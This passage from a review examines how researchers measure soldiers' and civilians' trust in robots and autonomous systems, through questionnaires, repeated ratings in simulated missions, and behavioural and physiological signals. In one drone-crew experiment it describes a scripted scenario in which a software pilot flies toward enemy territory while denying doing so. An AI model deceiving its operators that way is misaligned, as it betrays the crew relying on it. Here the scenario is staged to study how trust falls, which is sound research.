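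People's actions are stronger evidence than their statements about what they would do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand any of them over to automation. They completed Jian's scale after each of four five-minute trials, but their scores did not predict how much they used the automation. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high, and they handed over some kinds of task more readily than others. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. Still, it gives commanders no reason to use trust scores to predict what a crew will do.

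Comparing scores across studies is also difficult. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, found that 26.5 percent of the articles it covered used questions written for that study, and 20.6 percent used validated tools. Even researchers who choose an established scale often alter it. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues note that some replace "the system" with "the robot" and others shorten Jian's seven-point scale to five points.

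### Fifty-five cadets and a robot

One of the few surveys conducted after real field training was of cadets at the United States Military Academy. Researchers brought a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot to summer exercises, where squads could use it in a practice raid on an urban target and an attack from dense woods. Afterward, 55 cadets completed two paper questionnaires: the short version of Schaefer's trust scale and a set of ratings of their impressions of the robot.

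Cadets who found the robot more likable tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations with trust were 0.36 for perceived intelligence and 0.32 for perceived safety. Whether the robot seemed human-like or alive had no significant relationship with trust. The order of the three significant correlations is uncertain because, with 55 people, the plausible range is about 0.27 to 0.68 for likability and 0.10 to 0.57 for intelligence. These results therefore don't establish that a robot's likability matters more to soldiers than its intelligence.

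The correlations also don't show what causes trust. The cadets filled in both questionnaires at one sitting, so a cadet who had enjoyed the exercise might have rated everything higher. And the correlations describe differences between cadets, while changes in one cadet over time could follow another pattern. A cadet's trust might not rise as he grows fonder of the robot, even though cadets who like it more than their classmates do may trust it more.

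It is also unclear how much the cadets trusted the robot itself rather than its operator. The robot was only "pseudo-autonomous", because a researcher who knew its limits well walked with the squad and turned the cadets' spoken orders into commands. Exposure to the robot varied too, because cadets made their own plans and sometimes left it on standby. One survey item, which used the word "quiescent", confused so many cadets that the researchers dropped it.

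### A questionnaire for soldiers with armed robots

The US Army has tried to write a questionnaire that fits its soldiers better. In 2023 the Defense Department established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to find ways to assure that AI systems are trustworthy. For the center, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey studied trust in AI-enabled weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe gathering data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events.

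| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those projected for 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live fire | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated lethal drone and armed four-legged robot | Afterwards |
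| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used real systems with simulated munitions over three weeks | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Ran platoon exercises with a four-legged robot and AI planning software | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Trained with a drone (18 soldiers) or an armed four-legged robot (6) | Before and after training, then after use |

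The team used established scales but judged them too general for weapons in battle. The scales' developers had also validated them mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little soldiering experience. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, the laboratory wrote questions that compare the machine with a "battle buddy". The questions cover tasks such as staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision.

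Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the new questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike, on data from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event. Three of the four groups made sense: whether the machine follows the plan and functions, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of favourable questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction to what their wording suggested.

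They suspect that a few confusing or double-barrelled questions contributed. A double-barrelled question asks two things but allows one answer. A soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous to stand near can't express both opinions in a single rating of "The drone is accurate and safe to stand near". The sample was also small. Those three events involved 67 soldiers, enough for only six questions under one of the catalogue's guidelines, which calls for ten people per question.

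The programme went beyond one-time surveys. In the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust at four points over the three weeks. The live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. A malfunction there also kept two of the six soldiers working with the armed robot from finishing their practice. The 2025 article gives no trust scores from either event, so it does not show how far trust fell when the machines broke or whether it recovered.

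### What happens between two surveys

A survey could miss changes in trust because its questions aren't sensitive enough. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises this concern about teams that mix people and autonomous systems, since researchers developed the existing surveys to measure trust in people or in automation. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared Jian's scale, the multidimensional measure and a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found them equally sensitive to changes in trust. If that holds for soldiers, the choice of scale matters less than when they fill it in.

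Suppose a driver and a medic work with the same robot for five days, and each evening they rate their trust in it from 1 to 7.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Change, day 1 to day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Medic | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.4 |

A before-and-after survey records no change in either of them. A single survey on day 5 makes them look identical, and a single survey on day 3 makes the medic seem to dislike robots. None of these surveys would show that her trust collapsed and recovered within two days. On day 3 she might have refused to put a casualty on the robot and sent two soldiers with a stretcher instead. The robot's designers would not learn why she lost trust in it or why she regained it.

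People often answer the same question a little differently on two ordinary evenings, so the medic's rise from 5 to 6 in the table may be noise. A fall of four points is much harder to dismiss. Daily ratings would show the fall, but to learn why it happened, researchers would have to ask her or have her keep a diary.

Averaging trust scores across a squad can hide just as much. If a robot performs badly one day, lowering trust by two points for four soldiers, but its recovery raises trust by two points for four others, the squad's average stays the same. A commander who sees only the average will think the day had no effect.

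*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study, used Schaefer's scale after people had worked with a robot. It acknowledges that such measures may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust.

### Imagined machines, new machines and senior officers

Many surveys are about machines that the respondents have never encountered. In *What! You Want Me to Trust a Robot?*, Yagoda (2011) developed a trust scale, with some Army funding, from people's answers to questions about a written scenario. In the Picatinny wargame, soldiers gave their views on armed robots projected for 2040. Such answers help researchers learn what people expect, but a soldier risks nothing by trusting an imaginary robot. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, the survey records his guess about how willing he would be.

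Surveying soldiers after they have worked with a robot once solves only part of the problem. Two-thirds of the West Point cadets had no previous experience with military robots, and another fifth had very little. A cadet who estimates after a single exercise how often the robot will malfunction is extrapolating from a few hours. His answer may also reflect excitement at having a robot along, or surprise that it can climb stairs. Either feeling could fade within a week, and a first-day survey cannot distinguish it from lasting trust.

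Soldiers may also write what they think someone wants to read. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this tendency, called social desirability, among the weaknesses of self-reports. Rank probably makes it worse. A private whose company commander has publicly championed a new robot has a reason to rate it highly, particularly if his sergeant collects the forms. In a unit that prides itself on doing things the hard way, soldiers could feel pressure to rate it low. Anonymous forms that go straight to outside researchers should help, but they make it harder to match one soldier's answers over several weeks unless each soldier uses a private code.

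### Where surveys are the better tool

Surveys can reach far more people than researchers could interview or follow into the field. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle divided 798 participants among 32 conditions, or about 25 people per condition. Each condition combined one of four scenarios, one of the four dimensions of trust, and a change for better or worse. The aim was to test whether the multidimensional measure could distinguish, for example, a loss of faith in a robot's ability from a loss of faith in its sincerity. It would be close to impossible to stage that many versions of a robot's behaviour for real platoons.

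Varying a scenario also lets researchers isolate causes, which the cadet study could not do. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) had 118 people work with a robot in a simulated city to check the route ahead of a motorcade for threats. The researchers told half the participants that the robot relied on physical evidence, such as weapons its sensors detected, and the other half that it read psychological cues, such as facial expressions. They also varied the visible signs of danger, such as broken windows, across 24 scenes.

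Participants trusted the robot's verdict more when it matched the signs of danger around them. Several measures of their existing attitudes predicted trust better when the robot was described as reading people than when it was described as detecting objects. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions, they could attribute that difference to the description. In a field survey, soldiers who work with a weapon detector might also differ from those who work with other robots in training, mission or temperament.

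Surveys can place very little burden on soldiers. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cuts Jian's scale down to three statements about whether people feel confident in the machine, consider it reliable and can trust it. In two further experiments, with 182 and 180 people, the short form distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy versions of an AI assistant and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. Its scores reflected lapses in integrity, although none of the statements mentions integrity. Leaving out the full scale's statement about familiarity also makes the short form safer to use on long missions.

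An army could put those three statements, identically worded, to every company that receives a given robot. If one company scored two points lower than the others, researchers would know to go there and ask why, because the survey would not explain the gap.

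## Simulated missions with repeated trust ratings

To track how trust changes, researchers have people run several simulated missions with the same machine and rate their trust after each mission or phase. The researchers choose when the machine fails, so they can compare ratings from before and after the failure.

In most of these experiments, a hidden experimenter controls some or all of what the robot or software does, while the participants believe it is acting on its own. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the story.

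### A breakdown and a recovery

The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored an experiment in the video game Minecraft that measured trust over six phases. Each of the 22 teams had a coordinator and two operators, who each controlled a robotic combat vehicle on a reconnaissance mission. Hidden experimenters performed the vehicles' autonomous functions, such as alerting the operator to possible infantry. After each phase, which lasted 12 to 16 minutes, the 44 operators rated on a seven-point scale whether they could rely on their vehicle, the other operator, the coordinator and the team as a whole.

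In phase 3, one vehicle broke down, and the other had to drive to it so it could be repaired. In phase 6, one vehicle lost most of its vision, and the other had to lead it to the pickup point. The table gives the average ratings for all operators.

| Rating of | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 (breakdown) | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 (poor vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
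| Other operator | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Coordinator | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Whole team | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Trust in the vehicle fell by one point after the breakdown. It was still below trust in the people and the team in phase 4, but by phase 5 the average had returned to its earlier level, a recovery that took two phases, or about half an hour of work. If the researchers had asked only after the first and last phases, they would have recorded a fall of 0.3 and missed the larger fall and the recovery.

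The second failure lowered trust much less than the first. Relationship equity and the Bayesian formula would both predict this if the operators had more good experience with the vehicle by then. But the second failure was milder, since the vehicle could still move. Because every team experienced the failures in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of severity.

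In 18 of the 22 teams, the second operator's vehicle broke down while the first operator's still worked, yet the first operators lost more trust on average. Their mean rating fell from 6.1 to 5.0, while the second operators' fell from 6.5 to 5.6. The researchers suggest that having to go out of their way to help made the first operators think less of the vehicles in general. They go too far in treating the loss as confined to the first operators, because the second operators' ratings also fell and the analysis gave no reliable evidence that the two groups' ratings changed differently over time.

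### Losses over a longer period

Trust did not recover in a series of experiments on drone crews at Arizona State University. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), 22 crews photographed targets from a simulated drone. In each crew, two participants served as navigator and photographer, and a hidden experimenter played a software pilot. The crews flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes each, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. Sometimes the displays failed, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it.

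Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 at the end of the first session to 3.54 at the end of the second, on a five-point scale. The paper is inconsistent about whether higher scores mean agreement or disagreement, but the other answers make more sense if they mean agreement. Read this way, for example, the scores show a stronger wish to keep an eye on the pilot (4.18) than on the human teammate (3.30).

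With only two ratings, nobody can tell when trust fell. The second rating came soon after the cyberattack, so a crew could have trusted the pilot through nine missions and then rated it lower because it had just deceived them. Trust may also have fallen during the break between sessions. McNeese and colleagues suggest that participants thought over their first session and brought a negative opinion to the second. A rating at the start of the second session would have tested this.

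In the next experiment, reported in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 30 crews flew five missions in a single session of about seven hours. The first mission went smoothly and the next four included failures. Trust in the pilot was lower after the fifth mission than after the first. The failures probably contributed, but no crew flew all five missions without failures, so tiredness or boredom could also have contributed.

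Preparing people for an autonomous teammate's failures seems to reduce the loss of trust. In the same 30-crew experiment, Johnson, Demir and colleagues gave some crews training that emphasised the pilot's shortcomings and encouraged them to keep working with it when it failed (*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, 2021). These crews' trust held up better over time, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training. Crews whose training modelled the timely exchange of information took photographs faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. A commander therefore cannot conclude from steadier trust scores alone that a team will work better.

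Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to autonomy*, found that trust in an agent rose with repeated exposure to its behaviour, whatever the agent's characteristics. Participants also paid less attention to the agent's signalling system. That could be a sensible way to save effort, or it could make them slower to notice a later failure.

The results may differ because of what happened between failures. The Minecraft vehicles worked well enough after the breakdown for operators to see them succeed again. In the first drone experiment, every mission from the second onwards included failures, so the pilot never had a long run without failures in which to regain trust. A robot on a long mission could follow either pattern, depending on whether the unit can fix the fault.

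### Trust in the team after the machine fails

In the Minecraft experiment, operators kept their trust in the team when they lost trust in the vehicle. The researchers had predicted this for successful missions. But the team ratings were near the top of the scale throughout, and operators answered separate questions about each member, which made it easy to blame only the vehicle.

For the drone crews, whether team trust fell depends on which questions the researchers combine. McNeese and colleagues report that it fell from 3.24 to 2.35, a larger drop than for trust in the pilot. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same crews' questionnaires by grouping questions that people tended to answer alike and keeping the two main groups. One group reflected trust in the pilot, which fell between sessions,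 and the other reflected the human members' willingness to be vulnerable to each other, which did not change.

The second drone experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Bhatti and colleagues describe its findings inconsistently. In their results, they report that navigators trusted photographers less after the missions with failures than after the smooth one, but in their discussion, they say that trust between the human teammates tended to increase.

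The machine's place in the team may explain some of the disagreement. The Minecraft researchers acknowledge that operators may have supervised their vehicles more than they teamed with them. In the drone study, the machine was the pilot, one of three crew members, and the crew could not photograph a target without it. An infantry squad might lose little trust when one scouting robot fails, while a three-person crew that depends on a machine for every task might lose confidence in the whole team. None of these experiments tested this explanation by varying the machine's role.

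### A human's mistake and a robot's

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes a human comparison, without which it is hard to know whether people react differently to a machine's failure than to a person's. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built figures from blocks, following spoken instructions from either a person or a human-like robot. The first round went well. In the second, the teammate gave instructions containing a deliberate mistake, then admitted it. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more careful, and then gave correct instructions. Participants rated their trust after each round.

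| Average rating | Teammate | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
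| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by 1.31 points for the human and only 0.33 for the robot, although Guo had expected the robot's mistake to do more damage because people often hold machines to a higher standard. Ratings of competence fell by about two points for both teammates, so participants were not simply being lenient towards the robot. But over the same round they came to see the robot as considerably more benevolent, which cancelled much of the loss in its overall score.

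Participants may have liked the robot's admission that the mistake was its own, or just have been getting used to the robot. A third group, whose robot made no mistake, would have helped to separate these explanations. The human teammate may also have started with an advantage, because Guo recruited participants through friends and extended networks, and a friend or Guo's sister played the human. Guo did try to keep apart people who knew each other.

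Of the ratings, willingness to rely is the closest to the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. By the end, participants were as willing to rely on the robot as they had been at the start, but still clearly less willing to rely on it than on the human, even though they rated the two nearly equal in competence. A soldier might likewise agree that a robot is as capable as a comrade and still prefer to depend on the comrade.

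### Differences between people

Operators reacted very differently to the same failure, which the averages don't show. Before the breakdown in Minecraft, the standard deviation of the vehicle ratings (a measure of how far people differ from the average) was about 1.1 points. Afterward, it was 2.1 for first operators and 1.8 for second operators. Given their average of 5.0 and this spread, some first operators must have rated their vehicle near the bottom of the scale while others still rated it near the top.

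Interviews from the Bristol experiment on swift trust suggest why. Milivojevic and colleagues asked 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to search a mock building for gas leaks with two wheeled robots driven by hidden experimenters. Half the participants lost contact with both robots for three minutes, during which they saw the message "Robot is unavailable" whenever they called for help.

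Some participants thought the robots were being rude or selfish, while others assumed they were doing something more important. One first suspected a signal fault, then began to question the robots' integrity after three or four unanswered calls. Models that count failures do not distinguish between these reactions. Some participants also thought the blue robot was slower than the red one, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

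Participants also differed in how far their trust recovered. Some said they could trust the robots again once the robots responded, though less than before, and one called this "half trust". Others said that seeing the robots work again did not restore their trust. The questionnaires can't show how common each response was, because participants filled them in only before and after the search. Those who had the outage ended with lower trust than those who did not, but their searches averaged eight and a half minutes, which left only about two and a half minutes with working robots before the final rating.

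The evidence on how trust relates to crew performance is mixed. McNeese and colleagues report that trust in the pilot fell in low-, medium- and high-performing crews alike. But Demir and colleagues cite an earlier drone experiment, led by David Grimm, in which trust fell only in high-performing crews and stayed fairly constant in low-performing ones. Perhaps the better crews noticed more of the pilot's errors.

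McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than the others did, but the evidence is weak. On one question, whether they would tell the pilot about their own mistakes, low-performing crews scored 3.31 and medium-performing crews 4.35. High-performing crews scored 3.79, which was not reliably different from either. Trust between the human members differed more clearly, with those in low-performing crews wishing much more strongly to keep an eye on each other than those in high-performing crews (4.00 against 2.50). This distrust could have hurt the crews' performance or resulted from it.

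Demir and colleagues found that crews with moderate trust in the pilot recovered best from its failures. This fits the idea of calibrated trust, but trust accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in recovery.

These differences in trust may persist even after people spend a long time together. A computer model of crews on long space missions included crew members' conversations and their individual experiences with the automation. The simulated crew members did not converge on similar levels of trust, which was consistent with data from human participants. If squads behave the same way, one soldier's trust rating will not reliably predict another's, even after weeks with the same robot.

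### The hidden operator

Johnson and colleagues explain that using a hidden person in place of a machine lets researchers study many possible behaviours without spending the time and money to build an agent for each. The operator can also make errors at planned times, whereas a real agent might misunderstand one crew in the second mission and another in the fifth, which would make the crews hard to compare.

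The method works only if participants believe the machines are autonomous. In Bristol, nobody voiced any suspicion that people were driving the robots. The drone experiment provides weaker evidence. After the first session, high-performing crews gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 5 to the statement that chatting with the pilot felt like talking to a real person. The average fell to 2.34 after the second. These middling scores don't necessarily mean that crews had guessed the pilot was human, but anyone who did would have been rating their trust in a person instead of a machine.

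To make the drone's pilot convincing, the experimenter used a restricted vocabulary similar to that of a real software pilot, and participants had sheets showing how to phrase messages to it. But its failures followed a schedule, which would be a problem even if the disguise were perfect. A real robot's camera might fail whenever there is smoke, and soldiers who work with it for a month can learn to expect that. Scripted failures are therefore better suited to studying how people react to a surprise than how they learn a machine's limits.

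The disguise is also impractical for long missions, because experimenters would have to play the robot day and night for weeks. In a study presented at a 2024 IEEE conference, researchers instead paired participants with a fully autonomous agent in a virtual environment. They argued that earlier agents had been incapable of human-like teamwork, and that the field needs many closely spaced measurements from each person. The Delft experiment combined the two approaches. A language model helped the robot answer questions on its own during the building task, but the experimenter controlled its speech for the admission and the apology so that every participant heard the same words.

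### Short missions without danger

The longest of these experiments included less than seven hours of mission time. That is long enough to see trust fall and sometimes recover, but too short to show much about trust in a robot that has worked with a squad for 45 days. Participants also knew when the experiment would end, so they could put up with an unreliable drone pilot for an afternoon, whereas a soldier may have to plan the next month around one.

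Most participants were students or other young civilians, and only two people in the Minecraft experiment reported military experience. Soldiers might judge a failure more harshly because they understand its possible consequences, or more leniently because they are used to equipment that breaks.

Nobody was in danger, so participants risked little more than a poor score by trusting the machine. Some imagined real danger, though this did not make them vulnerable to it. After the Bristol outage, one participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

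### How asking can change the answer

Rating trust repeatedly may change it. An operator asked after every phase whether he can rely on his vehicle may start watching it for faults. He may also stick to his earlier answers to seem consistent, which would hide a real change in his trust. Researchers could check for these effects by having some teams rate their trust after every phase and others only after the last one. If the final ratings differed, the earlier questions had probably influenced them.

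Another approach is to let people decide when to rate their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), Dekarske, Bales and colleagues had 65 students direct a robot arm that moved coloured blocks in a simulated space station. One of its two control programs always put the blocks in the right place, and the other got half of them wrong. The program could change after every four blocks, and a label on the screen showed which one was running. Participants could move a trust slider from 0 to 100 whenever they liked.

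Participants changed their rating during only 556 of the 2,061 moves they watched. On average, they lowered it by 14.7 points with the unreliable program and raised it by 16.3 with the reliable one, though individual changes varied widely. These averages don't show that trust is gained as easily as it is lost, because the unreliable program's average includes its correct moves. The slider also kept its position when the program changed, so someone who rated one program 80 and the other 50 would move it 30 points at each switch, even if their opinion of both stayed the same.

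The timing of the ratings is more informative. According to the researchers' model, participants were at least seven times as likely to adjust the slider at any given moment after the robot had placed a block as before. In a survey afterwards, 85 percent of responses mentioned accuracy or block placement as a reason for changing trust. A few people used the slider differently, including one who moved it to see whether it would affect the robot.

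Because participants could choose whether to update their ratings, an unchanged slider is hard to interpret. The participant may have felt no change in trust, or may have been busy with the next block. Dekarske and colleagues note that resetting the slider and prompting people would produce more ratings but would also distract them from the task. Even a two-second question could be too distracting for a soldier steering a robot past a possible ambush.

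## Behaviour, speech and body signals as signs of trust

If even a brief question can distract a soldier at a dangerous moment, researchers need signs of trust that they can record without asking. A robot's log can show when its operator took over the controls, and a chest strap can record the operator's heartbeat for a whole mission. Such records might reveal changes in trust between questionnaires. Some researchers also hope that machines can use the records directly. A robot could then explain its route when its operator's trust started to fall. Both uses depend on whether the records reflect trust or something else.

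### Taking over, checking and looking

The most direct evidence of trust is what people do with the machine. An operator who keeps taking over the controls probably doubts it. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) list such signs for an hour-long simulation in which one person works with drones and ground robots to find bombs, enemies and trapped civilians. They count accepting a robot's request for help as a sign of trust, and opening its performance statistics or nudging it to work faster or more carefully as signs of distrust. They also count a quick reply to a robot's message as a sign of distrust, reasoning that a worried person stays alert. But someone might also reply quickly because the robot's earlier messages were useful.

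Gaze is also an ambiguous sign of trust. *Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that operators look less often at automated systems they trust, but an operator may also look away because another task needs attention.

Reliance is a particularly poor guide to trust when people have little choice. In the simulated search, only the ground robots can clear rubble and only the drones can reach rooftops, so participants have to use them even if they distrust them. A soldier ordered to use a robot is in a similar position. Letting people choose between delegating a job and doing it themselves would help, but a busy soldier might still delegate to a robot he distrusts. Workload also affected how readily the Army aviators in the earlier simulator study accepted automation.

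### Moving beside a robot

In the Bristol gas-leak experiment, two robots stopped answering half the participants for three minutes. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, also tracked movement, using ultrasound beacons on the participants' hard hats and on the robots. Whenever a robot was within two metres of a participant, they measured how closely the two matched each other's changes in speed. They used cross-approximate entropy, which rises as two sets of readings become less alike.

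Ten participants who had the outage had usable movement tracks. Those whose movements became less synchronised with the blue robot's afterwards tended to lose more trust, with a correlation of −0.65 between the change in entropy and the change in trust. For the red robot the correlation was −0.42, which could easily be chance with ten people. The blue robot's correlation is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about −0.91 to −0.03. Participants without an outage showed no reliable link between entropy and trust for either robot.

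Webb and colleagues suggest that lost synchrony could give early warning of lost trust, but acknowledge that people may have struggled to get back into rhythm after the interruption. Participants rated the robots together, so the ratings cannot show whether trust in the blue robot fell more than trust in the red one.

Simpler measures, such as distance and message counts, would have been misleading. Participants stayed closer to the blue robot, apparently because the demonstration before the search led them to set off in the direction it was going. Those who experienced the outage sent the blue robot an average of 18 messages, compared with 7 for the others, presumably because it kept failing to help. They ended up trusting the robots less, but a program that counted messages as reliance would have scored them as trusting the robots more.

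### Predicting trust from six sensors

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) combined behaviour with body signals. Twelve people looked for troop movements in simulated satellite data, helped by software that labelled each item as showing troops or not. They could leave a label alone, or open the evidence and agree or disagree. They worked with four versions of the software on four separate days. Each version was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language.

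Sensors recorded each participant's heart activity, breathing, eye movements and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. A cap recorded the brain's electrical activity and, using infrared light, its blood oxygen. The researchers also used "embedded measures", which come from the task itself, such as the share of labels a person checked. Questionnaires before the experiment covered the participants' backgrounds and attitudes to automation.

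Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". Each person gave 192 ratings, for a total of 2,304. The model learned to predict these ratings. A selection procedure called LASSO started with about 680 candidate measures and discarded those that added little to the prediction. It kept 320 on average, and the model calculated trust as a weighted sum of those.

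To test the model, the researchers withheld one of the six trials that each person completed each day, trained the model on the other five and predicted the ratings in the withheld trial. They did this ten times with different random choices and measured accuracy with Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their average)

This model scored 0.64, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score for always guessing the average rating. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.21 for always guessing the average.

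However, the researchers had trained the model on other trials by the same people. When they withheld all of a person's data, the predictions became less accurate. They do not report how large the drop was, and leave accurate prediction for new people to future work.

A model can score well on familiar people without detecting any change in their trust. Suppose half the soldiers in a unit average a trust rating of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, and each soldier's ratings typically vary by 0.1 around his own average. A model that always predicts each soldier's average would have a Q² of 0.90 but miss every rise and fall. The experiment's predictions did follow many changes within people, but they were less accurate for participants whose trust swung sharply. In one test, the typical error was 0.21 for one such participant and 0.07 for the best-predicted participant.

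The model was also never tested on a new day, because its training data included five other trials from the same day with the same version of the software. On a long mission, it would have to work weeks after it was trained, when the soldiers were more tired and the machine might have changed. Rindfuss and colleagues concede that wearing all six sensors in real operations is unrealistic, and hope that one or two will eventually be enough.

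### Two studies of brain activity

Two related studies used only electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links between brain regions predict trust better than the strength of the signals in each region. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to treat trust as something that develops over time.

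| | Bales and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Task | Overseeing a simulated robot arm for about an hour | Checking satellite labels on four days |
| Trust ratings | Whenever the participant chose | Every 30 seconds |
| Data withheld for testing | Randomly chosen ratings | Whole trials |
| Main result | Links between regions usually gave smaller errors than signal strength | Correlation with ratings of 0.60, against 0.49 and 0.36 for simpler models |

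In the 2025 study, two electrodes counted as linked when their waves stayed in step for 0.4 seconds. The researchers described the resulting network with measures such as how tightly the links clustered, and built a separate model for each person. Using links among frontal and central electrodes instead of signal strength reduced the typical error for all ten participants. For nine of them, the error fell by 0.001 to 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

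For the tenth it was 0.52, but the large gain mostly reflects how badly the signal-strength model failed. The percentages that Bales and colleagues report imply that the model's typical error for this person was about 0.78, whereas always guessing 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

The 2026 model reduced 372 EEG measures to two hidden values that change over time, and estimated trust from them. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the trust ratings, so they accounted for roughly 36 percent of the variation. Its typical error was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for a simpler model that also took time into account and 0.170 for one that did not. The difference between the first two errors could be due to chance, so most of the improvement seems to come from modelling how trust changes over time.

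The 2026 test was stricter in one respect, because it withheld whole trials rather than random ratings. When researchers withhold random ratings, a test rating may come moments after a training rating, before either trust or the brain signals have changed much. But Qin and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards and used later readings in a trial to refine estimates of earlier trust, which a live system could not do. Neither study tested a model on someone it had not been trained on.

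The studies also differ on which brain signals to use. The 2026 model relied heavily on slow waves of 1 to 4 cycles per second at the front of the head. Bales and colleagues had discarded everything below 9.5 cycles per second, because blinking contaminates slow waves and people might blink differently when they report a change in trust. Qin and colleagues used a statistical method to filter out this contamination. If some remained, their model could have been partly tracking blinks.

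### The Army's toolkit and a test with seven soldiers

The US Army Research Laboratory has proposed a toolkit that combines evidence about trust in a team from questionnaires, the content and flow of crew communication, behaviour such as gestures and facial expressions, and body signals such as heart rate and pupil size. The aim is to link changes in trust to events in a mission and to intervene when trust becomes too high or too low. The laboratory has begun to build software for the toolkit, including a module that counts words expressing, for example, positive or negative feelings. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes using team trust measures with crews in live gunnery.

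Crowell and colleagues examined about 300 possible indicators of trust in data from a combat vehicle simulator. Seven experienced soldiers operated a command vehicle and two robotic vehicles over two weeks, in 17 scenarios of about an hour each. People drove the robotic vehicles and fired their guns, so "trust in machines" here mostly means trust in aids such as target recognition and voice commands. The soldiers completed trust questionnaires after the missions, and the table shows how their answers on two of the scales correlated with body signals.

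| Average reading | Trust in crewmates | Trust in the aids |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Heart rate variability | 0.22 | −0.30 |
| Breathing rate | −0.21 | 0.31 |

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between beats, and it tends to fall under stress. Soldiers who reported more trust in the aids had faster heart rates, faster breathing and less variability, whereas those who reported more trust in their crewmates had more variability. If this pattern is real, a rise in variability alone could not show whether a soldier was losing trust in the aids or gaining trust in a crewmate.

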